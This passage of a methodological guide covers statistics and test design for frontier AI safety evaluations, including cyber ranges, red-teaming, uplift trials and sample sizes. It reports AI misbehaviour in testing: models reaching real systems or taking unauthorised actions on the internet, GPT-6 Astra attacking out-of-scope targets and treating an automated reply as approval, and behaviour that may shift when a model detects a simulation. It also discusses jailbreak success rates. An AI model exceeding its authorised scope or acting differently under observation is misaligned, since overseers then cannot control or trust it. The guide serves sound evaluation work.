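| End-to-end simulation | Months to build, then hours per attempt | The model has the bottleneck skills, or nobody can name a reliable bottleneck |
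| Expert red-teaming | Hours to months of specialists' time | The claim is about safeguards, or about weaknesses that nobody has listed yet |
| Controlled trial of uplift | Usually the highest, because it needs many participants | The harm depends on what people can do with the model's help |

A comparison with a released model can justify a release in two ways. The new model may be less capable than one already considered safe without safeguards, or it may be about as capable as one made safe by safeguards and have the same safeguards itself. Both arguments depend on the earlier safety judgment being correct. Evaluators also have to watch for changes that benchmarks miss. The Forum notes that a model with a qualitatively new ability, such as using a computer, may need separate assessment even if it looks weaker on traditional benchmarks. This would apply to the invented model if its predecessor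 could suggest code but not run it.

Companies rely heavily on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI values them as the only type of evaluation that is easy to compare numerically over time and between companies. That makes them good for tracking progress, but it doesn't show that the scores measure risk.

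A bottleneck test checks for a skill that attackers can't do without. If neither they nor the model have it, evaluators can rule out that whole path to harm without testing the other steps. But this works only if the experts have picked the right skill. The Forum warns that a model without that skill may still help attackers in some other way. Attackers can also combine two models that would each fail alone, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out. If the model does have the skill, evaluators learn only that one obstacle is gone.

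An end-to-end simulation tests the whole task, so evaluators don't have to guess which step is hardest. A demanding recent example is AISI's Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. AISI told the models to take control of one protected part of the network and gave them no hints about how to do it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

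This is strong evidence that both Astra models can take over a hardened simulated network without human help, but weaker evidence about real companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an intruder, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. All three made the task easier. However, the network lacked the old, forgotten machines that tend to help intruders in real networks, which may have made the task harder.

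Expert red-teamers search for weaknesses and change their approach as they learn. They are good at showing that a weakness exists, and one serious discovery can refute a claim. But they choose their attempts instead of sampling them, so their results don't give a success rate. If they find nothing, the reassurance this provides depends on their skill and how long they looked.

Of these designs, only a controlled trial directly measures what people can do with the model. The evaluators randomly assign participants to work with or without it, then compare the two groups. Guesses about the result can be wrong. METR, for example, found that AI agents unexpectedly slowed software developers down. The Forum points out that a rigorous trial removes obstacles that real attackers would face, such as getting into a laboratory and obtaining materials. It considers these trials too resource-intensive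 to run for every model and suggests running them periodically.

Evaluators can usually start with the cheapest design and move to a more expensive one only if the result doesn't settle the decision. In the invented example, they go straight to a simulation because the claim is about complete intrusions by a model acting without human guidance.

### Sampling tasks from the population in the claim

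The invented claim is about a success rate across a population of office networks, so the evaluators need networks that represent this population. The simulated networks they already have may not, because people usually build those as interesting puzzles for courses or competitions. The solutions may also be online and in the model's training data.

A better method starts by listing the differences between real networks that could affect an intruder's chances, such as size, the age of the software, and how well the important server is separated from everything else. The evaluators estimate how common each kind of network is, perhaps from a security firm's client records, and draw networks at random in those proportions. If they are especially worried about small clinics, they can draw extra clinic networks to get a more precise result for clinics, and give each of those networks less weight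 in the overall average.

Every network in the sample should have some way in. AISI planted a route in its earlier simulated networks but not in Zero Energy. Until some person or model succeeds on a network without a planted route, nobody can tell whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because the task was impossible. In a rule-out test, impossible tasks lower the success rate and make the model look safer than it is. But when test builders plant a route, a model may do well just by looking for the kinds of flaw they like to plant.

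Evaluators should vary the prompts as well as the models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends using several kinds of prompt for each task, because small differences in wording can change what a model does.

### Baselines and the scoring rule

A success rate is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. The blog post *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* criticises Google DeepMind for claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous cyber capabilities without saying what score would imply safety.

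The right baseline depends on the claim. Evaluators should compare the model with experts if the worry is that it could replace one. If the worry is how much the model helps amateurs, they need a baseline of amateurs working without it. The Forum lists the participants' time, incentives, expertise and access to outside resources as choices that affect the result. For example, almost any model will look impressive when compared with people who have only one hour and no internet access.

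The evaluators write the scoring rule before the runs. A yes-or-no score suits the invented claim, because the marked file either leaves the network or doesn't. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to pass or fail, and objects that this ignores how severe the failures are. The invented rule has this fault, because it scores the theft of an appointment list the same as the theft of ten thousand patient records.

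Partial credit for completing some of the steps gives more detail. The Forum notes that it can track progress on difficult tasks and so show earlier signs of growing ability. But it shouldn't go into the headline rate, because an average score of 50% could describe either a model that gets halfway through every network and steals nothing or a dangerous model that completes half of them.

The rule also has to exclude some methods, such as tampering with the scoring program, since real networks don't have one. And it has to cover attempts that go wrong for other reasons, such as the unrelated infrastructure fault that cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. If AISI had counted that run as a failure, the success rate would have been 92% instead of 100%.

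An error that helps the model is harder to deal with. AISI disclosed its setup error and plans to test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside. In a test with a fixed threshold, evaluators should repair the faulty network and repeat every attempt on it, including the failed ones. If they investigated only the successes, they would find only the errors that had helped the model.

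### Elicitation as a procedure

A low score supports a rule-out claim only if the evaluators tried hard to make the model succeed. They can do this in five steps:

1. Remove the safeguards, by using a variant that doesn't refuse and switching off the classifiers.
2. Give the model the tools that the attacker in the claim could obtain. The developer's own post-training staff, who refine the model after its initial training, often know which tools and prompts work best.
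3. Tune the prompts and the scaffold on separate tasks. Tuning them on the test tasks would give the model hints about the answers. The evaluators read the failed attempts to find out whether a bad prompt or a broken tool caused the failure, because they can fix those.
4. Allow several attempts at each task.
5. Raise the compute budget until the gains flatten.

Allowing a model several attempts at a task can greatly raise its score. The blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes how Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on single attempts, and later got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow multiple attempts. Anthropic at one time planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily.

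The threshold has to be set for the same number of attempts as the score. If the invented model had a 5% chance of success per attempt on every network, it would have a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A 5% limit per attempt would therefore be equivalent to a 40% limit on a ten-attempt score.

Zero Energy illustrates how much a compute limit can matter. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, and its fastest run cost about $50, which is roughly 22 million tokens at the same price per token. Unless the model had used fewer tokens under a limit, a limit of 10 million would probably have left no successes, and a limit of 73 million would have left about six. AISI described the results as the models' minimum capabilities and said that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the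 model could improve them.

When extra compute stops improving the results, the model may have reached the limit of its ability, or the scaffold may be losing track of long runs. If the scaffold is at fault, extra compute will help again once someone fixes it. Evaluators can check by reading the longest failed attempts. They shouldn't treat a correct conclusion as evidence that their tests were adequate. According to the post on companies' reports, one of Meta's models did lack dangerous cyber capabilities, but Meta was wrong to believe that its tests had shown this.

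Elicitation also makes testing more dangerous, because evaluators run a capable model without safeguards and encourage it to carry out attacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models tested this way got into real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate incident at AISI, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and it took unauthorised actions there. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has since temporarily stopped many evaluations that involve internet access. Removing internet access can lower a model's score because the model can no longer look up documentation, but evaluators can give it an offline copy.

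### Why safeguard tests need their own design

In a safeguard test, evaluators leave the safeguards on, exactly as customers will meet them, and concentrate on getting past them. They also have to read the result differently, because attackers share whichever method works. A safeguard that stops 99% of known jailbreaks gives little protection if the remaining 1% includes a universal jailbreak.

For this reason AISI also measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, says that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, although AISI could still get past every system it tested. The figure depends on the experts as well as the safeguards, and a team that has practised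 on one model will probably be quicker with the next.

Evaluators can also test how well a person or system searches for failures. Anthropic built an automated system to look for jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers, and compared it with the outside participants in its bug bounties between April and September 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met its goal of at least matching them. If so, Anthropic has more reason to trust the system's search when it finds nothing, though the company judged the comparison itself.

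Many safeguard tests report an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these rates often can't support claims that one system is safer than another. They treat the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, defined by a threat model with three parts: the criterion for success, the distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which attackers work. The probability also depends on how evaluators combine several attempts at the same goal. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and both tests measure them accurately. The paper likens an invalid comparison to a medical study that compares three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one, which would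 be unfair at any sample size.

The way a team combines attempts can by itself greatly change the success rate it reports. If each attempt against a set of safeguards has a 4% chance of success, a team that counts single attempts reports 4%, while a team that makes 25 independent attempts at each goal and counts the goal as reached if any of them works reports 64%. Judges can also distort the rate. If 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge catches them all but also wrongly flags 3% of the failed ones, the measured rate is about 4%. Judges can also miss successful attacks. Business Standard, reporting on Anthropic's recommendations, gives the example of an AI judge that rates an answer containing harmful information as safe because it also includes a warning.

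Running the same test on both systems removes much of the difficulty of comparing them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's released models, which let them compare models from both companies using the same attack set and judge.

Tests that use single prompts have a further weakness, because attackers can work towards a harmful answer over a whole conversation. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 proprietary models with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates:

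| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 resisted attacks better than Claude Opus 4.6 on single prompts but worse in conversations, so a buyer who saw only the single-prompt results would choose the wrong model for resisting a persistent attacker. Settings also matter, since turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut the attack success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco found no such difference in any public benchmark or model card it reviewed.

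Comparing models within a column of the table is safer than comparing the two columns for one model. Nova Micro did better in conversations, but the extra turns can't explain this, because an attacker with several turns can always stop after the first. The two attack sets must have differed in other ways, perhaps in what the attackers asked for.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends testing conversations by having one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This is stricter than grading each answer separately, but it makes the failure rate depend on the length of the conversation. A model with a 1% chance of failing at each turn would fail about 18% of 20-turn conversations, so evaluators have to use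 the same conversation length for every model they compare.

Anthropic also argues that refusal rates can reward the wrong behaviour. A model that refused every question about suicide would get an excellent score while failing people who need support. Similarly, a model that won't explain how to defend a network is useless to the staff defending one. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Neither measure is informative alone, because a developer can always improve one by letting the other get worse.

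### A propensity test: AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra

To test propensity, evaluators need a situation in which a model could misbehave without being asked to. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes one that AISI built before the release of GPT-6 Astra. The model worked on a security test inside a simulation, with its cyber classifiers off. AISI counted the runs in which the model completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against targets outside the scope of the test. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

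Vague instructions about scope can't fully explain why Astra attacked simulated internet targets. AISI reworded its instructions to restrict the test to a list of local systems, and Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. This rewording was a simple causal test. Anthropic's paper distinguishes causal tests, which examine whether a particular change alters a model's behaviour, from observational tests, which examine how the model behaves.

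Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. People could reasonably disagree about whether an attack after such a reply is unsanctioned, so the scoring rule should also cover this case.

The results show that Astra sometimes attacks out-of-scope targets without being told to, at least in simulation. They also support the claim that it completes such attacks more often than its predecessors under these conditions. They don't support an estimate that Astra would do this in 29% of real security work, because the test represents only one kind of situation, not the range of tasks that customers set. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main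 limitation. AISI concludes only that it is "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" elsewhere.

The results also cannot show how often the released product would complete an attack, since OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it had no tendency to attack, or because it tried and lacked the skill to finish. Evaluators can separate these explanations by counting attempts as well as completed attacks.

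### The test design for the invented model

In the hypothetical coding model example, the evaluators keep the checkpoint, tools and safeguard settings named in the claim and add the following details.

| Part of the design | What the evaluators write down |
|---|---|
| Task pool | 200 simulated office networks, generated from 20 layouts in the proportions that a security firm finds among its clients; a quarter resemble small clinics |
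| Development set | 40 networks from 4 layouts, used only for tuning |
| Test set | 160 networks from the other 16 layouts, kept away from the model until the test |
| Check on the tasks | A professional tester breaks into every layout, and a program confirms that each network still has a way in |
| Budget | 10 million tokens per attempt, with no time limit and no internet, but with an offline copy of software documentation |
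| Success | The marked file reaches a machine outside the network |
| Partial credit | One point for each of six stages, reported separately and never counted towards the 5% |
| Allowed | Using passwords left in shared folders, which the networks contain as often as real ones do |
| Disallowed | Tampering with the scoring program or with the computer that runs the simulation |
| Interrupted attempts | Repeated if the model's own actions did not cause the fault |
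| Human baseline | 10 professional testers and 20 IT support workers, with two working days per network, the same tools, internet search but no AI, and a bonus for success |

The development and test networks come from different layouts because a prompt tuned on one layout could contain hints that help on every network generated from that layout.

The evaluators check the token budget on the development networks. Complete intrusions are too rare to show which budget works best, so they use partial credit here, although it doesn't count towards the result. With limits of 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 million tokens, the model completes an average of 2.1, 2.9, 3.4 and 3.5 of the six stages. Going from 10 to 20 million tokens adds almost nothing, so the evaluators keep the 10-million-token limit in the claim. If the average had kept rising, they would have had to raise the limit and rewrite the claim. They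 also check that no run completed an intrusion after passing 10 million tokens, because an average can hide a few late successes.

An attempt would cost about $23 at the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. One attempt on each of the 160 test networks would cost about $3,700, much less than building the networks or paying 30 people for the baseline.

The claim sets a fixed limit of 5%, so the human results can't change whether the model passes, but they can change how management interprets a pass. Suppose the IT support workers complete 4% of their intrusions without AI, and the model also completes 4%. The model is then no better at a single attempt than the person who might misuse it. But that person needs two days for each attempt, and could pay for the model to make a hundred attempts unattended over a weekend.

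## How many runs are enough

Suppose the invented coding model completes 3 of 124 simulated intrusions. Its observed rate is 2.4%, about half the 5% limit in the claim. But with so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 6.1%. This range is a confidence interval, the set of true rates that the evaluators can't reasonably exclude given the result. Because the interval includes 5%, the evaluators can't yet tell whether the true rate is below the limit. To tell, they would need the whole interval to be on one side of 5%.

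### From the threshold to a number of attempts

The upper end of the interval matters most for this claim, so the evaluators use a one-sided 95% upper bound, which falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time. A model whose true rate is 5% or more therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing.

The smallest test that achieves this allows no successes. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the model fails any one attempt with probability 0.95, and fails *n* independent attempts in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. The evaluators need this to be below 0.05:

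0.95ⁿ < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 5%, evaluators need 59 attempts with no successes, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. To allow one success, they add the probability of exactly one, *n* × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, to the probability of none, 0.95ⁿ. The total drops below 0.05 at 93 attempts. Allowing two successes takes 124 attempts.

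| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 17% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 23% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 28% |

All three tests are equally strict with a model at the limit, but the smallest often fails safe models. With 59 attempts, a model that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 45% chance of at least one success, which is enough to fail it. The evaluators choose 124 attempts and allow two successes. This gives the 13% false-alarm rate in their decision rule, assuming that a typical safe model has a true success rate of about 1%. A model at 3% is also under the limit but would usually fail. To pass such a model 80% of the time, they would need over 600 attempts.

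With 124 attempts, 11 or more successes would put the whole interval above 5%, and 3 to 10 would be inconclusive. The evaluators treat an inconclusive result as a flag because they and the developer have agreed that a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

Running more attempts doesn't fix a weak test, because poor elicitation can still hide an ability. For this reason, the evaluators assumed a detection rate of only 90% for their better test, even though 124 attempts catch 95% of dangerous models at the limit.

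Detecting rarer harms takes far more attempts. After *n* attempts with no success, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n* (the rule of three). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this rule to tests that send a model harmful prompts. If none of 520 prompts gets a harmful answer, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. That bound may be low enough for a model with a few vetted users, but not for one that answers millions of questions a day. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a widely used set of 313 prompts would produce no harmful answers 73% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

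Evaluators also need a suitable formula for the interval. The textbook interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many observations roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that this usually makes the error bars much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. The formula fails worst when there are no successes, which is the result a developer most hopes for. With no successes in 59 attempts, the textbook standard error is zero, which implies that the true rate is exactly zero.

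### Repeating the same tasks

The table assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the evaluators had only 10 networks and let the model attack each one 12 times. That makes 120 attempts, almost as many as they planned. But if the model can't break into a network the first time, it will probably fail the next 11 times for the same reason, so the repeats add less information than new networks would.

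The intraclass correlation measures how much less. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. At 0, a repeat is worth as much as a new task, and at 1 it is worth nothing. With *m* attempts per task and a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of attempts is approximately the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If the correlation is 0.3, this gives

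120 / (1 + 11 × 0.3) = 120 / 4.3 ≈ 28.

Even with no successes, the upper bound would be about 10%, twice the limit. An evaluator who ignored the clustering would report a bound of 2.5% from the same data.

The assumed correlation of 0.3 is probably not too high. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had two models answer each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use, 64 times. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest came from the hardest questions, where the weaker model was right only 6.6% of the time. Of these cases, that one is the most similar to an intrusion test with few successes. With a correlation of 0.6, the 120 attempts would be equivalent to about 16 independent ones, and the upper bound on the success rate after no successes would be 17%.

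Mustahsan and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed budget of runs. If *n* is the number of tasks and *B* the total number of runs, the variance of the average score is

σ_b² / *n* + σ_w² / *B*,

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of the same task. Only the first term depends on how the evaluators divide the runs, and it shrinks as they add tasks. In the paper's example, where tasks differ a great deal, 4 runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of 10 tasks. This ignores the cost of building the extra tasks.

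Whether clustering matters also depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of test items) from generalized accuracy (performance on all the items that could have been included). It tests both ideas on 22 language models and three benchmarks. If the invented claim were only about those 10 networks, the bound of 2.5% would be correct. But the claim is about a population of office networks, so the evaluators need generalized accuracy and its wider interval.

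Confusing benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy can change the conclusion of a comparison between models. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models may differ significantly in the first but not the second. An evaluator could then say that one model did better on this test, but not that it would do better on similar questions.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each item and the ability of each AI model together. These gave narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions about the data. Evaluators can also use them to see where extra runs would help. The AI models tested averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Their answers to a given table question were more consistent, so an evaluator would learn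 less from repeating those questions. A rule-out test with two successes or none, though, provides very little data for fitting a mixed model, and the simple calculation is easier for a sceptical reader to check.

The invented design has a milder form of the clustering problem. Its 160 test networks come from only 16 layouts, so 124 attempts would average nearly 8 per layout. With a correlation of 0.3 between networks that share a layout, those attempts would provide about as much information as 41 independent ones. The evaluators therefore change the design before the test. They generate 124 networks, each with its own layout, and the model attacks each one once. A program still confirms that every network has a way in, but the professional tester now checks only a random sample. At $23 per attempt, the runs cost about $2,900.

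This supports a conclusion about the average across all office networks, but not about small clinics, which make up a quarter of the sample. Even if the model failed on all 31 clinic networks, the upper bound on its success rate for clinics would be 9%. If the developer wants to claim that the rate is below 5% for clinics too, the evaluators need to test at least 59 clinic networks.

Measurements can also be correlated because they come from the same organisation. Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audited 71 quantitative results on AI progress and found that 52 came from one METR programme. A flaw in the programme's shared tasks or methods could affect all 52, so they are not independent replications.

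### Retries and run-to-run noise

Scores vary between runs even when the tasks stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Setting the temperature (which controls randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero did not remove the variation. An apparent gain of two or three points from a single run may therefore be noise.

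Evaluators shouldn't calculate the effect of retries from an average success rate. In the same data, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 88% of them at least once in five attempts, but it solved only 52.9%. The agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so many of its retries went to tasks it was very unlikely to solve. Similarly, an attacker with one target may get in easily or not at all.

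Evaluators also have to define what counts as an attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let a model submit up to 999 answers in one run and counted the run as a success if any answer was correct. This raised average scores by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, compared with counting only the first answer. In the invented test, a model that tries 50 passwords during one intrusion has made one attempt, because the claim defines an attempt as a run of up to 10 million tokens.

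McFadyen and colleagues treat a task as within a model's reach if at least two of five independent runs solve it, which excludes lucky one-off successes. This standard is sensible for tracking progress but would be a poor way to rule out a capability, because a model with a 5% chance of success per run would meet it only about 2% of the time.

### AISI's 32-step cyber range

Long simulations are expensive, so evaluators often have to draw conclusions from about ten runs. AISI's The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early checkpoint of this model finished 3 of 10 runs, the first complete successes by any model. A later checkpoint finished 6 of 10, according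 to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The 95% Wilson intervals, which suit small samples, run from about 11% to 60% for the early checkpoint and from 31% to 83% for the later one, so they overlap a good deal. If the checkpoints were equally capable and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time. These runs alone therefore don't establish that the later checkpoint is better. AISI has other evidence that it is, including 3 successes in 10 attempts at a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before.

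Three successes in ten runs still show that the capability exists, because one genuine success is enough. The result would also refute a claim that the model succeeds in fewer than 5% of runs on this network, since a model with a 5% success rate would succeed three or more times in ten only about 1% of the time. The model's reliability remains uncertain. At a true rate of 11%, an attacker would need about 20 independent tries for a 90% chance of success, but at 60% three would be enough. A company can decide whether the model needs safeguards without knowing which rate is right, but it would need to know that to estimate how many attacks to expect.

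Failures in so few runs show much less. AISI gave several older models only five runs each with the full budget of 100 million tokens, and none of them finished. The upper bound on the success rate after 0 of 5 is 45%, so these results can't show that an older model was less capable than the early Mythos checkpoint.

The intervals also describe just one network. More runs would narrow them but would not show how the model does on other networks. To estimate time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a given reliability, AISI uses a larger set of shorter tasks and repeatedly resamples both the tasks and the runs. This accounts for clustering, but only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, so the estimates for long tasks remain uncertain. Intervals also don't account for the effect of too small a token budget. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached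 100 million tokens, and AISI concluded only that it was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks to which an attacker already had access.

### The Hong trial of biology uplift

Evaluators running a controlled trial can't simply add participants after a disappointing result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices do complex laboratory work, which the researchers describe as the largest and longest of its kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the steps for building a virus from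 its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The preregistered main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

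The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They estimate that, at the rate they observed without AI, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, the trial would have needed 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

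The researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range containing the true value with 95% probability, given the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86%. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. This is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis with the same result.

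The trial's usefulness depends on how much uplift a developer would require before adding safeguards. If the developer had set the threshold at AI making novices at least 5 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task, the pooled estimate would support doing without the safeguards for mid-2025 models and users like these. If the threshold were 2 times, the result would be inconclusive because the interval includes 2. The trial also can't show that AI gives no uplift, because the interval extends well above 1.

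The trial is also a weak basis for releasing a newer model. Its participants had four hours of training in using AI and didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

### Many tests, and stopping early

A release decision usually depends on several tests. Suppose the developer releases a model only if it passes ten tests like the one with 124 attempts. A model above the limit on any test still has at most a 5% chance of passing that one, so adding tests doesn't increase the chance of missing a danger. But a model with a true rate of 1% on every test would pass all ten only about 25% of the time, if the results are independent. The developer should therefore expect some false alarms and agree beforehand how to follow them up, for example with a larger test of the same ability.

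If one pass out of many is enough, however, more tests make a false pass more likely. If a developer tests ten checkpoints, all with a true success rate of exactly 5%, and releases whichever one passes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted chance of a false pass by the number of tests, which lowers it from 5% to 0.5% for each checkpoint. With no successes allowed, each checkpoint then needs 104 attempts.

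Comparisons between models need similar care. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for analysing evaluations, reanalysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Researchers often use a milder correction that limits the expected share of findings that are false. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies it to a set of primary tests and labels the remaining analyses exploratory. This correction suits research, where one wrong finding in twenty may be tolerable, better than release decisions, where a single wrong finding could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

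Stopping early causes a related problem. Suppose the hypothetical evaluators check their results after 59, 93 and 124 attempts, and pass the model the first time it meets the limit in the table. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing any single check, but about a 9% chance of passing at least one of the three.

The evaluators can stop early if they plan for it. They could allow a 2.5% chance of error at each of two checks, passing the model after 72 attempts if none has succeeded, and otherwise after 142 if at most two have. A model with a true success rate of 1% would finish early about half the time, and the full test would take only 18 more attempts than the original plan.

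Evaluators need many more attempts if they check the results after each one. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a bound that holds at every sample size simultaneously, so evaluators can stop whenever the interval clears the threshold. With its formula, they would need about 1,220 attempts without a success to get the bound below 5%. Much of the increase comes from this formula being loose for rare events, and tighter ones exist.

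*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that Bayesian probabilities remain valid whatever rule ended the data collection, because they depend only on the data and the prior. This requires that tasks come in random order and that the model doesn't change during the test. The prior also matters more, so a developer and a critic who start from different priors may disagree about when to stop. The 9% error rate from repeated checks still applies, since the Bayesian calculation gives the probability that this model is below the limit but doesn't guarantee how often the procedure will pass a model at the limit.

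In the invented example, the evaluators keep the plan of 124 attempts with a single check at the end. They could stop at the third success without weakening the rule, because the model has already failed by then. They decide to finish the runs anyway, because the developer would respond differently to a success rate of 3% than to one of 30%.

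## Checking that the score means what the claim says

Suppose the invented coding model completes only 1 of its 124 simulated intrusions, which is a pass under the agreed rule. The pass would be misleading if the network scanner crashed in most attempts, or if the model noticed it was in a simulation and stopped trying.

Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports a particular inference from a score, so the same test can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. METR (2026) made this distinction explicit in its summary of a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. METR had access to the model for ten business days, tested it on five tasks, and used the results to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not offer the results as a check on any threshold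 in Anthropic's policies or as evidence about the model's alignment. Anyone using the scores for either purpose would need a further argument.

### Four inferences and how to check them

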